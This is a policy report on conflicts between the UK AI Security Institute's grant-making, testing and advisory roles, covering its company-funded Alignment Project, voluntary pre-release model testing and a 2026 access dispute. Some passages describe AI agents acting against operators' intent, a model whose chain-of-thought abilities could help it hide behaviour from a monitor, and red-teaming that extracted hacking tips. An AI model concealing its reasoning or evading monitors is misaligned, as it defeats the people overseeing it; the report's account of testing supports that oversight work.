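# Conflicts between funding, testing and advisory roles in a government AI institute

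## Three roles in one government institute, and how they can conflict

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before the models are released to the public. They also award research grants and advise ministers and officials on the risks of AI. Developers (companies that train advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) are involved in all three jobs, because they supply the models for testing, help fund the grants, and are the subject of much of the advice. This could create a role conflict, in which doing one job well gives an organisation a reason to do another badly.

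### Origin, powers and place in government

Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, at the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It took over from the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers said in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that its purpose was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. They also specified that AISI is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for a developer's decision to release a model.

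In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave the institute its present name and a narrower remit. Writing to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and left bias and freedom of speech to other parts of the department.

AISI was not set up by an act of parliament. Ministers created it by their own decision, as Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, and it cannot compel a developer to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily and can lawfully refuse. In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that as long as cooperation is voluntary, nobody can be sure that AISI will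 see a new model before the public does, that a developer will admit to an incident, or that anything will happen if public testers and the company disagree about a model's safety. Ministers decide AISI's duties, powers and independence and can change them, whereas a statutory body has them set by an act of parliament.

In July 2026 a government reorganisation broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. In October 2026 AISI's home page still described it as a directorate, an internal unit, of DSIT. But when Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's two directors, gave evidence to MPs that month, the Cabinet Office's most senior official sat on the same panel, according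 to the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

The choice of host department affects role conflict somewhat. The Cabinet Office, which houses the testers, took over AI strategy and the spread of AI through the public sector in the same move, so it also has the job of getting civil servants to use AI. DSIT had promoted AI too, so this combination was not new.

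### Grant-maker, testing partner, adviser

As a grant-maker, the AI Security Institute (AISI) pays researchers outside government to work on problems such as how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. It puts the sum at more than £15 million. Its main grant programme, the Alignment Project, takes contributions from AI companies as well as public funds. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder. They worry about overstretching its technical staff, and do not discuss who else funds the grants.

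AISI is best known for testing. Its staff measure, for example, how far a model can help with a cyber-attack, how easily a user can get round its safeguards, and whether it could evade human control. The founding document promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", because at the time most testing of the strongest models was done inside the companies that made them and nobody outside could verify the results. AISI is also a partner to those companies. It says it works with them to improve their safety and security, and uses its privileged view of how they develop models to support their safety-related decisions. This help may well make the models safer, but it is a different job from testing them.

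The adviser's role has grown with the technology. When the AI minister updated Parliament in September 2026, the evidence on capabilities came from AISI, whose tests had found that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) also told MPs that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Such advice feeds into decisions about the developers and about AISI itself. The business committee counts the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework, and another parliamentary committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth", as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Officials weighing such proposals would naturally ask for AISI's advice, and AISI has a working relationship with the companies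 that would have to comply.

Money reaches these roles by separate routes. The state pays for the testing. In mid-2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million of funding per financial year, plus priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. In October the Chancellor promised it an additional £120 million, a little under two years' worth of that budget, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) attached no period to the figure. Company contributions go into the grant pool and out again to outside researchers. They do not pay the testers. (The same Treasury package included up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, but those go to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, not to AISI.)

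Developers do not pay AISI to test their models. But its testers need developers to provide the models, and no amount of Treasury funding can buy them if a developer refuses.

### Conflicts of interest and conflicts between roles

The usual definition of a conflict of interest is narrower than the everyday one, which people often apply to any arrangement like this. The 2003 public service guidelines of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, define it as a situation where a public official has private interests "which could improperly influence the performance of their official duties and responsibilities". The guidelines distinguish between actual, potential and apparent conflicts. Suppose an official owns shares in a developer. The conflict is actual if the official is testing that developer's model, and potential if the official works on something unrelated but might move to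 the testing team. It is apparent if the official sold the shares last year but outsiders believe the official still owns them. An apparent conflict cannot improperly influence the official's work, but people may trust the results less.

Conflicts of interest can also be personal, as a dispute over another British public body shows. Matt Clifford, chair of the research funder ARIA, took a job with Anthropic in 2026 and planned to remain chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also asked whether some conflicts are too serious to be handled by recusal, which means withdrawing from decisions that affect one's own interests.

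Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Leung then became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). All four are public posts, and holding them together involves no private gain. Any conflict would be between the duties themselves, since the Prime Minister's adviser worked on economic growth as well as security, while AISI's technology chief helped to run the tests. The OECD's definition does not cover a case like this. Its usual remedy, in which a person steps aside from a decision, does not fit either, because an institute cannot step aside from one of its own jobs.

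Two other remedies are structural separation and a firewall. Structural separation gives the conflicting roles to different organisations, each with its own head and budget. A firewall keeps the roles in one organisation and uses internal rules to stop people, money or information in one role from reaching another. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes a different change, making AISI an independent, non-regulatory body at arm's length from ministers. This would protect it from political pressure but would not by itself separate its grant-making from its testing.

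The worst outcome both remedies are meant to prevent is capture, in which a public body's decisions steadily come to favour the industry it deals with. This can happen without bribery or even bad faith, because officials who share a background with the people they oversee, talk to them every week and need their help may come to see things their way. A House of Lords committee recommended stronger governance in DSIT and the regulators to guard against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*.

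### Five ways a conflict could work

A role conflict gives people a reason to behave badly but doesn't show that they have. To find out whether anyone has acted on it, one needs to know how the pressure would reach them and what evidence it would leave. The examples in this table are invented.

| Mechanism | Example | Evidence that would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leverage through money | A developer hints that its next contribution to the grant pool depends on a gentler test report. | Contributions that shrink after critical findings; letters that link the two; contributors with a say over topics or winners |
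| Leverage through access | A developer embarrassed by one report supplies its next model late, or not at all. | Dates of access set beside dates of critical reports, for several developers |
| Self-review (judging work that one has funded, designed or advised on) | AISI pays for research on a safeguard, then tests a model that relies on it. | Better marks from AISI than from outside testers for methods it had a hand in |
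| Softened advice | Officials leave a developer's name out of a briefing because a testing agreement is up for renewal. | Findings that disappear between draft and final version; advice milder than the test results behind it |
| Confidential results | AISI learns under a secrecy clause that a model is good at defrauding banks, and cannot tell the financial regulator. | Contract terms that bar disclosure; a regulator that learns late of a fault AISI already knew about |

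Leverage through access looks the most serious of these, because AISI has no substitute for what the developers provide. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before allies received them. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration then dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

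The episode proves that AISI is dependent, but not that a developer has used the dependence to influence a test, since the reported motive had nothing to do with AISI's findings. There were earlier refusals too. In *MPs on AI*, Rowe described how a committee found that the young institute could not get some developers' models for testing before release, and called on the government to name any developers that had refused. The evidence in the table's second row would require a record of who gave access and when, but Rost finds no mechanism that requires anyone to report a refusal to Parliament or the public. Developers could also influence a report without refusing access, if staff toned it down because they feared a refusal, and a record of access would not show this.

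Companies probably have less financial leverage over AISI's testers than they would if they paid for tests directly. If every company stopped contributing to the grants, the testers would still have their salaries and computers. Any financial pressure would have to come through managers who wanted to keep a successful programme going, which is possible.

There may already be an example of self-review, though it concerns AISI's conduct more than its grants. Narayan's statement to Parliament covered a series of incidents over the summer of 2026 in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did things their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported incidents. Reporting its own incident counts in AISI's favour, but if ministers then asked AISI to judge how serious that incident was, the institute would be assessing its own conduct.

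Most advice to ministers stays private, so it is hard to tell when it has been softened. One exception is de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, in which AISI's two directors warned that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence of this speeding up development. Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, transcribes the exchange in which Burnham read the passage to MPs. Developers facing calls for regulation would hardly have chosen that message, so the letter is evidence against the idea that AISI goes easy on them, but only slight evidence, because the passage is about AI companies in general. Criticism of one company by name, shortly before its next model was due for testing, would be stronger evidence.

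Under its founding document, AISI was to share its findings with regulators "appropriately" and through voluntary channels. It was also to be a trusted intermediary for companies that hesitate to share information with government or with one another. Developers may tell AISI more because it cannot punish them, but the more they tell it in confidence, the more it may know that a regulator does not.

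### Four questions for any such body

Four questions bring these mechanisms to light, whether an organisation tests AI models, licenses reactors or certifies aircraft.

An institute's roles can have different funders, as they do at AISI, so a single figure for its budget is not enough to show who pays for each role.

Developers can withhold access from AISI, and it has been clear since September 2026 that the US government can persuade them to do so.

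It matters who picks the grants, who signs off the test results, and who releases the model or changes the law. If the same people make several of these decisions, they could end up reviewing their own work.

It matters whether the testers can publish a finding that a developer or a minister dislikes, or send it to a regulator, without asking permission. The directors wrote the November letter, but the Prime Minister told MPs that he would make it public that afternoon.

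## The Alignment Project: research grants paid for partly by AI companies

The Alignment Project, AISI's main grant programme, pays for research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. AISI launched it in July 2025 and leads its coalition of public, philanthropic and corporate funders. At least two of the corporate funders, OpenAI and Anthropic, also give AISI their models to test. In a written answer in March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister told MPs that AISI's tests had found many weaknesses, which developers such as these two fixed before release.

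### Who put in what

The fund opened with more than £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, its first backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the British public research funders UKRI and ARIA, and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. Together they offered researchers grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in AWS credits, and venture capital for start-ups. The credits are in effect vouchers for time on Amazon's computers, so they cannot pay salaries.

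OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project in February 2026, along with Australia's AI safety institute and several smaller funders, and total funding rose to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million but gives no figure for Microsoft's.

| Company | Joined | Contribution as announced |
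| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Computing resources, no sum given |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | A grant of £5.6 million ($7.5 million) |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | "Support", no sum given |

The entry for Anthropic comes from *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. OpenAI's contribution appears to be cash. The company calls it a grant in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and the charity Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer it.

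It is unclear how much of the £27 million is money and how much is computing, because neither government announcement specified whether the totals include the AWS credits. OpenAI and AWS account for 39% of the fund if the £27 million includes all £5 million of credits, or a third of a £32 million total if the credits are additional. Both figures are minimums for the corporate share because they exclude Anthropic's and Microsoft's contributions. The announcements don't give AISI's own share either, so outsiders can't tell whether the state or the companies put in more.

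The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one application in thirteen. If all £27 million goes to those 60, the average grant is £450,000. Many of the projects are far from any product. Two economists, Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems, and a Stanford team is studying a training method whose results would be easier to predict.

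AISI and ministers both promised a second round for the summer of 2026, and AISI repeated the date to applicants on the page *Our priority research areas*. AISI later withdrew the promise, and now says on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason, and the 2025 competition may be the only one.

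### From application to grant

AISI set out the selection process for applicants in two documents, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and the longer AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). A proposal goes through five steps:

1. The applicant submits an eligibility statement and a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem. AISI's team checks the applicant's legal status and finances and looks for signs of fraud.
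2. Research sponsors, who are AISI researchers, judge the eligible proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether anyone could use the results) and the team's capacity to deliver. A proposal has to pass on all five.
3. Each shortlisted applicant works with a sponsor for three or four weeks. The sponsor advises on scope, method, risks and budget, and checks the final draft.
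4. A panel that excludes the sponsors reviews the full applications and makes recommendations. Each funder may also review and score applications by its own criteria.
5. A Selection Board makes the funding decisions.

AISI keeps sponsors off the panel to avoid what it calls "advocacy bias", since a sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to win. This is a sensible safeguard, but it covers only the end of the process. The first stage eliminated about 700 proposals and the second eliminated 41, so roughly 94% of rejections happened before the independent panel had seen any proposals. Some of those 700 will have been ineligible. AISI's sponsors judged the rest and had about a week scheduled to do it, because AISI had set the dates before it knew how many people would apply.

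AISI's staff have most of the power over who gets a grant. This limits how much a company could steer the results, at least through the formal process.

A company could influence funding decisions at the fourth step. The rules do not mention a veto, but a funder may not need one, because funders seem to choose which projects to support with their own money rather than pool it. The funding agreement is between "the funder(s)" and the researcher's institution, some funders accept applications from for-profit companies while others don't, and AISI recommends a shorter duration for projects that it funds directly. In an answer of 5 March 2026, also on Parallel Parliament, a minister called the programme "a funding consortium". In a consortium, a company that dislikes a proposal can leave it for others to fund. The proposal might still get a grant, but from a funder with less money.

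OpenAI says its grant did not affect the selection process and only increased the number of already vetted projects that the fund could afford. The dates mostly support this. AISI published its research priorities in July 2025 and planned to decide on grants in November, three months before OpenAI's contribution became public. But OpenAI's statement doesn't rule out that it picked from the vetted list. Anthropic and AWS had backed the project since its launch, when their representatives welcomed it without mentioning selection. It is not public whether any company used its right to score.

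### Recusal, ownership and the right to publish

The AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants only that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, to keep the assessment fair. It did not define a conflict of interest, say when a reviewer must withdraw, or say whether a funder's ties to an applicant matter. AISI may well have fuller internal rules, as most public grant-makers do, but applicants and outsiders cannot check them.

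Researchers own whatever they develop with the money. In return, they grant the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence to use it, which the project can pass on to others. AISI did not list who may receive such a licence, so a developer in the coalition could conceivably use the work without paying. This could matter for software, but not for a published theorem, which anyone can use anyway. Start-ups have different terms, under which private funders invest in exchange for shares and so gain a financial interest in the success of a safety product.

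The rules on publication should worry researchers more. Several applicants asked about them at a webinar in August 2025, one of them because there seemed to be "multiple funders in the background". AISI replied that any restrictions would depend on the type of project and the source of the money, and advised researchers to clarify requirements with the funder before releasing results. It expected complications mainly with venture capital, where an investor may want to protect commercial information. Under these rules a corporate funder could also ask for a say over publication, though there is no sign that one has. The funding agreements would show whether any funder has a say, and a standard clause giving every grantee the right to publish would have removed the doubt.

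### Advisers with ties to developers and grantees

Seven outside experts advise the AI Security Institute on the programme's "direction and research focus". Their role is more than nominal, but it does not include choosing who receives grants.

Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor advising the fund, was also on OpenAI's board when the programme began, as Transformer pointed out. OpenAI contributed to the fund seven months later. The government listed only Kolter's Carnegie Mellon post, both at the launch and in the press release announcing OpenAI's money. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, is listed as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which does not fund the programme but trains models of the kind AISI tests. Four of the other five advisers work at universities or research institutes, and the fifth, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced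 AI.

A good board with no such ties would be hard to assemble, because so many of the field's leading researchers have worked with or for developers. Kolter's two roles are also compatible for most purposes, since OpenAI and AISI both want alignment research to succeed. The roles could conflict over which research to favour, because an OpenAI director has a duty to OpenAI and might reasonably think that the most useful research is whatever helps with the kind of model OpenAI builds.

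The other potential conflict involves Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the advisers, who founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. When AISI announced the results, it described three projects, starting with LawZero's. The project may have deserved its grant, since Bengio is among the most cited researchers in AI and the proposal, for an AI system that makes predictions and has as few goals of its own as possible, fits the programme's aims. But AISI's published rules separate the panel from the sponsors and do not mention the advisers. In the OECD's terms, this is at least an apparent conflict. AISI could have dealt with it by adding a sentence to the announcement saying that Bengio had no part in the decision, if that is true.

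Two of the Alignment Project's funders, ARIA and Anthropic, have a similar link. ARIA's chair took a lobbying job with Anthropic, which prompted the complaint in the House of Commons letter. The complaint was about ARIA's independence in general, and nothing connects it to a particular grant.

### What £5.6 million could and could not buy

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the £27 million fund. For scale, it equals about 8.5% of AISI's separate £66 million annual budget. The headline of UKTN's *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) would lead a hurried reader to conclude, wrongly, that the companies pay the people who test them.

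If OpenAI had threatened to withdraw its £5.6 million over a critical test report, the fund would have risked losing about twelve projects, based on the average grant size. That loss would have hurt university researchers but not AISI's testers. The government could also have covered the gap, which is less than 5% of the additional £120 million that HM Treasury promised AISI in October 2026. And a company has little leverage once it has paid a one-off contribution, especially if there is no second funding round.

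Companies could also gain influence less directly, for example over the choice of topics. Under the heading of actionability, AISI asked applicants to consider how their research meets "industry or regulatory needs" for developing and deploying AI safely. This is reasonable for applied research, but it favours questions that developers already find useful. Alignment research is also research into making AI systems work better, and ministers presented the fund that way, describing alignment as the removal of a barrier to AI adoption. The call would be less inviting to a researcher who wanted to ask whether companies should build a certain kind of system at all, although AISI did accept proposals on governance and policy. It is hard to blame the companies for this emphasis, because AISI was interested in alignment long before OpenAI contributed, and an entirely public fund might have had the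 same priorities.

Funding can also create goodwill towards the companies. David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, called the support of OpenAI and Microsoft "invaluable" in the February announcement, which ministers timed for an international AI summit in India. A writer on the news site DIGIT called £27 million a rounding error next to the trillions going into AI development. OpenAI was then close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion, so it received a minister's public thanks for a grant worth less than a thousandth of one percent of its value. It seems unlikely that AISI's testers would soften a report out of gratitude for grants to other people. Ministers are perhaps more likely to be influenced, because they decide whether to regulate these companies and have appeared beside them as partners.

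The most serious possible conflict here is self-review, in which AISI tests methods it helped to develop, and it has little to do with corporate money. AISI's researchers screen a proposal, help to rewrite it, typically hold monthly calls with the team once it has a grant, and review the final report. By the time a developer builds the resulting method into a model and AISI tests it, people at AISI will have spent a year or two on the method and may be inclined to judge it favourably.

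The AI Security Institute (AISI) awards up to £200,000 per project through one of its smaller schemes, the Challenge Fund. It tells applicants on its *Grants* page that their work could be applied to "real world model testing" and support technical advice on policy. This is a good reason to fund the research, because a testing institute needs better tests. But one institution could then choose a method, advise the researchers who developed it, use it to judge companies and recommend it to ministers.

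No case has come to light of AISI judging a method too favourably because it had funded it, and it is too early to expect one. AISI announced the grants in February 2026 and recommends that projects last between six months and two years, so many will not finish before 2027. Refusing company money would not remove the problem, because AISI would be just as attached to methods it had funded with public money. The companies' involvement makes the problem somewhat worse, because a developer that helped pay for a method and then adopted it would benefit if AISI judged it favourably.

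### The case for pooling

The main argument for taking the companies' money is that alignment research had little funding. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer, a newsletter whose main funder is Open Philanthropy. The Alignment Project started with $20 million, and its funding then nearly doubled. ARIA's publicly funded programme on safe AI was larger, with £59 million already committed, but the Alignment Project reached people whom the field had not reached before, including economists and cognitive scientists.

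Pooling funds also seems better than the likely alternative, in which a developer supports outside research through its own grant programme, writing the call, picking the winners and setting the terms. Under AISI's scheme, civil servants wrote the call and did the first screening, and about a dozen other funders were involved. Researchers who would hesitate to take a grant directly from OpenAI may be comfortable with one from a government-led fund.

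OpenAI also argues that outsiders are better placed than developers to pursue ideas that don't fit any company's plans, and that such ideas will matter most if today's methods stop working. This argument is persuasive, but it also supports keeping developers out of the selection of proposals. A company that scores proposals by its own criteria will tend to favour ideas that resemble its own, so the research will lose some of the independence that OpenAI values.

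The conflict of interest is also milder because developers and the public want much the same thing from this research. A company that pays for a trial of its own drug can lose a great deal of money if the result is bad. A developer that pays for alignment research has no comparable reason to hope for a particular answer, because a method that fails is no use to it. The interests of developers and the public diverge later, when AISI does its other job of judging whether a finished model is safe enough to release.

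The best objection to pooling is that the government didn't need to do it. Funding twelve more grants publicly would have cost about a month of AISI's budget, and nobody would have had to explain the arrangement. The computing credits are harder to replace because experiments on large models need a lot of computing, though a government can buy that too. The fund probably did more good than harm, and the risk to AISI's tests from OpenAI's contribution looks small. The published rules make that risk look larger than necessary, because they let funders score proposals but don't disclose which funders did.

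### The AI Biosecurity Lab: company support at arm's length

Much larger corporate pledges followed in October 2026. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, offered British academic labs $250 million in computing over five years for research on the safety of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). Ten days later the government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

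The lab gets £100 million from the state and up to £200 million from two developers (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. None of the companies' contributions are in cash (Stan, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Their stated value is probably higher than what the companies will spend, since it presumably reflects what customers pay for the models, which is more than it costs to run them.

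| | Alignment Project | AI Biosecurity Lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known company share | At least 21% (OpenAI alone) | Up to 67% |
| Form | A grant from OpenAI, computing credits from others | Credits, model access and technical support |
| Who receives it | Outside researchers, whom AISI helps to choose | The lab itself |
| Legal position | A programme of a government institute that tests the donors' models | An independent non-profit |

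Ministers could have given this work to AISI, which already studies biological risks. They set up a separate organisation instead. Whether or not they intended it, this structural separation kept £200 million of company support away from the people who test those companies' models. The Cabinet Office says the lab is independent so that it can move at the speed of a private company and attract philanthropic money.

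The lab will depend on its donors far more than AISI depends on those of the Alignment Project. The companies provide two-thirds of the lab's resources and control access to the models on which the credits can be spent. A developer that stopped contributing to AISI's grants might still supply its models for testing, but one that withdrew from the lab would take away both its money and its models.

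This matters less for a lab that develops vaccines than for an institute that judges AI models, but the lab will also study biological risks "enabled by advances in AI", so it could find that a donor's model helps people make a pathogen. It will work with Britain's medicines regulator on how to regulate drugs designed by AI, a subject in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (another of the lab's partners) may all have a commercial interest. When the government announced the lab, it had not named a director or the members of the scientific advisory committee, which will include people from industry. It also had not explained whether the donors would have a say in what the lab studies or publishes.

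## Testing models by agreement with the companies that make them

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to give it access. The developer also decides what the testers see and for how long. In an answer on Parallel Parliament, a minister said AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025 and described the testing as voluntary collaboration with developers.

### How a test runs

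AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, is the most detailed public account of the procedure. Parts of it describe arrangements AISI wanted but did not have, and practice has probably changed since.

Before a model arrives, AISI staff design the tests and draft the report around them, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers comment on the plan. AISI calls this preregistration. It is mainly meant to save time, because a company may be about to release the model. It should also make a report harder to soften, since staff who wanted to drop an awkward result would have to depart from a plan their colleagues had approved. Outsiders could check whether staff followed the plans only if AISI published them.

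AISI wants both the version of the model that the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. It also asks to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, talk regularly with the company's own testers, and see their results. Developers have agreed to much of this. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were supplying non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. But AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models, according to a May 2026 New York Times article reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

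AISI's plan sorted tests into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two devising attacks by hand, and the most serious cases need several weeks of work by specialists. AISI can complete all three tiers only if it has several weeks, and the developer sets the release date.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is an example of what happens when time is short. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, includes AISI's results. AISI looked at whether a monitor could catch the model misbehaving by reading its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. Astra could solve much harder maths problems than its predecessor without writing any notes. It also followed instructions about what its notes should contain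 in 93% of samples, up from 48%. Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing.

AISI did not test whether Astra can actually evade a monitor. It could not finish its tests of the model working as an agent, and it had limited time for the rest. Under AISI's own scheme, worrying results from quick tests should trigger slower ones. The quick tests of Astra gave worrying results, but OpenAI released the model before AISI had finished the slower tests. In OpenAI's defence, its own tests had found a similar weakness, and it published AISI's caveats along with the results.

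The card also lists some information that AISI lacked. On long simulated cyber-attacks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing, and AISI had planned to use such summaries to monitor its own cyber tests. AISI also couldn't rule out that Astra had been trained on some of the maths problems, though more information about the training would help to settle this.

AISI tries to report its findings to the developer before a model is released. In spring 2026 its red team, the staff who attack models to expose their weaknesses, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the New York Times that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". The think tank CEPA reports that in 2025 AISI found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed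 them all before release.

The public sees much less than the developer does. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* says the institute will publish only "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. AISI also keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that, at one point, AISI had tested 22 unnamed models but had published only two detailed evaluations.

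AISI has named more models since then. Its blog has separate 2026 assessments of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. No Google model appears in the titles or summaries of posts listed there up to late October 2026, although AISI has found major safety gaps in Google's Gemini too. Google may have negotiated more control over publication, or AISI's results on Gemini may appear elsewhere, for example in Google's own system cards.

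In these accounts, AISI doesn't specify who decides what counts as proprietary, or whether a developer can read a report before publication and ask for cuts. Some right to object is reasonable because AISI handles trade secrets and instructions for breaking safeguards, but a right to remove an embarrassing result would be much harder to defend. The testing agreements would show which of these rights developers have.

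### Independent check and constructive partner

In its 2024 account, AISI gave several reasons for outside testing, two of which are in some tension. One is that outside testers' "independence and absence of conflicts of interest" gives them the legitimacy to check companies' claims about their models. The other is that they make models safer "by acting as a constructive partner" to developers. The UK government still uses both descriptions. Its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists independent testing and close collaboration with developers one after the other, as if they were parts of the same job.

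The roles of partner and tester are usually compatible. A partner who never finds a fault is no use to a developer, and a tester who breaks a safeguard and then explains how has done both jobs.

The two aims conflict over publicity. A constructive partner would consider the testing of GPT-5 a complete success, because AISI found the flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and nobody was hurt. An independent checker would also want the public to know how the model performed when AISI first received it. People who see only the final version can't distinguish a company that did careful work from one that relied on AISI to find the flaws. AISI shouldn't publish a flaw before the developer has fixed it, but it could routinely publish the number and severity of flaws afterwards.

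AISI's advisory and testing roles also conflict when it has to judge something it helped to improve. In July 2026 its staff described how they attack the monitoring systems that AI companies use on their own agents. If a company rebuilt its monitor on AISI's advice and AISI later assessed the new one, AISI would be reviewing its own work, as with the research methods it funds.

There is a third difficulty, over secrecy, and here AISI has put independence first. A full partner would show developers exactly how its tests work. AISI instead wants guarantees that companies won't log its tests, and it wants to share enough to earn trust "without revealing our full testing methodology". This is sensible, because a developer that knew the questions could train its next model to pass them. (CEPA praises AISI for publishing its methods through Inspect, its free testing software, but publishing the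 software is not the same as publishing every test.)

### What the partnerships cover

AISI's relations with the largest developers go well beyond testing. The table's sources are the posts AISI lists and, for Google DeepMind's sharing of models, CEPA.

| Company | Testing | Work beyond testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Published pre-release results since November 2024 | Joint study, with the Alan Turing Institute, of how attackers could corrupt a model through its training data (October 2025) |
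| OpenAI | Published pre-release results since December 2024 | Continuing work to strengthen safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Shares models before release | A research memorandum (December 2025) |
| Microsoft | Tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards (May 2026) | Research on how society can withstand AI risks |

Joint research gives testers and developers a shared interest in a project's success, and scientists who have written a paper together may find it harder to criticise each other. But joint research can still produce unflattering results. The study with Anthropic suggested that attacks through training data may be easier than researchers had believed, which is a problem for every developer.

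Ministers went further than AISI in 2025, when they signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that covered the use of AI in public services as well as work on security. This makes the government a potential customer of the companies whose models it tests. If AISI found a serious fault in a model that civil servants were already using, the finding would embarrass ministers as well as the developer. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but pressure to soften such a report could come from inside government, even if the developer did not ask for changes.

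### The access dispute of autumn 2026

The US government began controlling who received American models some months before the dispute over AISI. In June 2026 it temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). By July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

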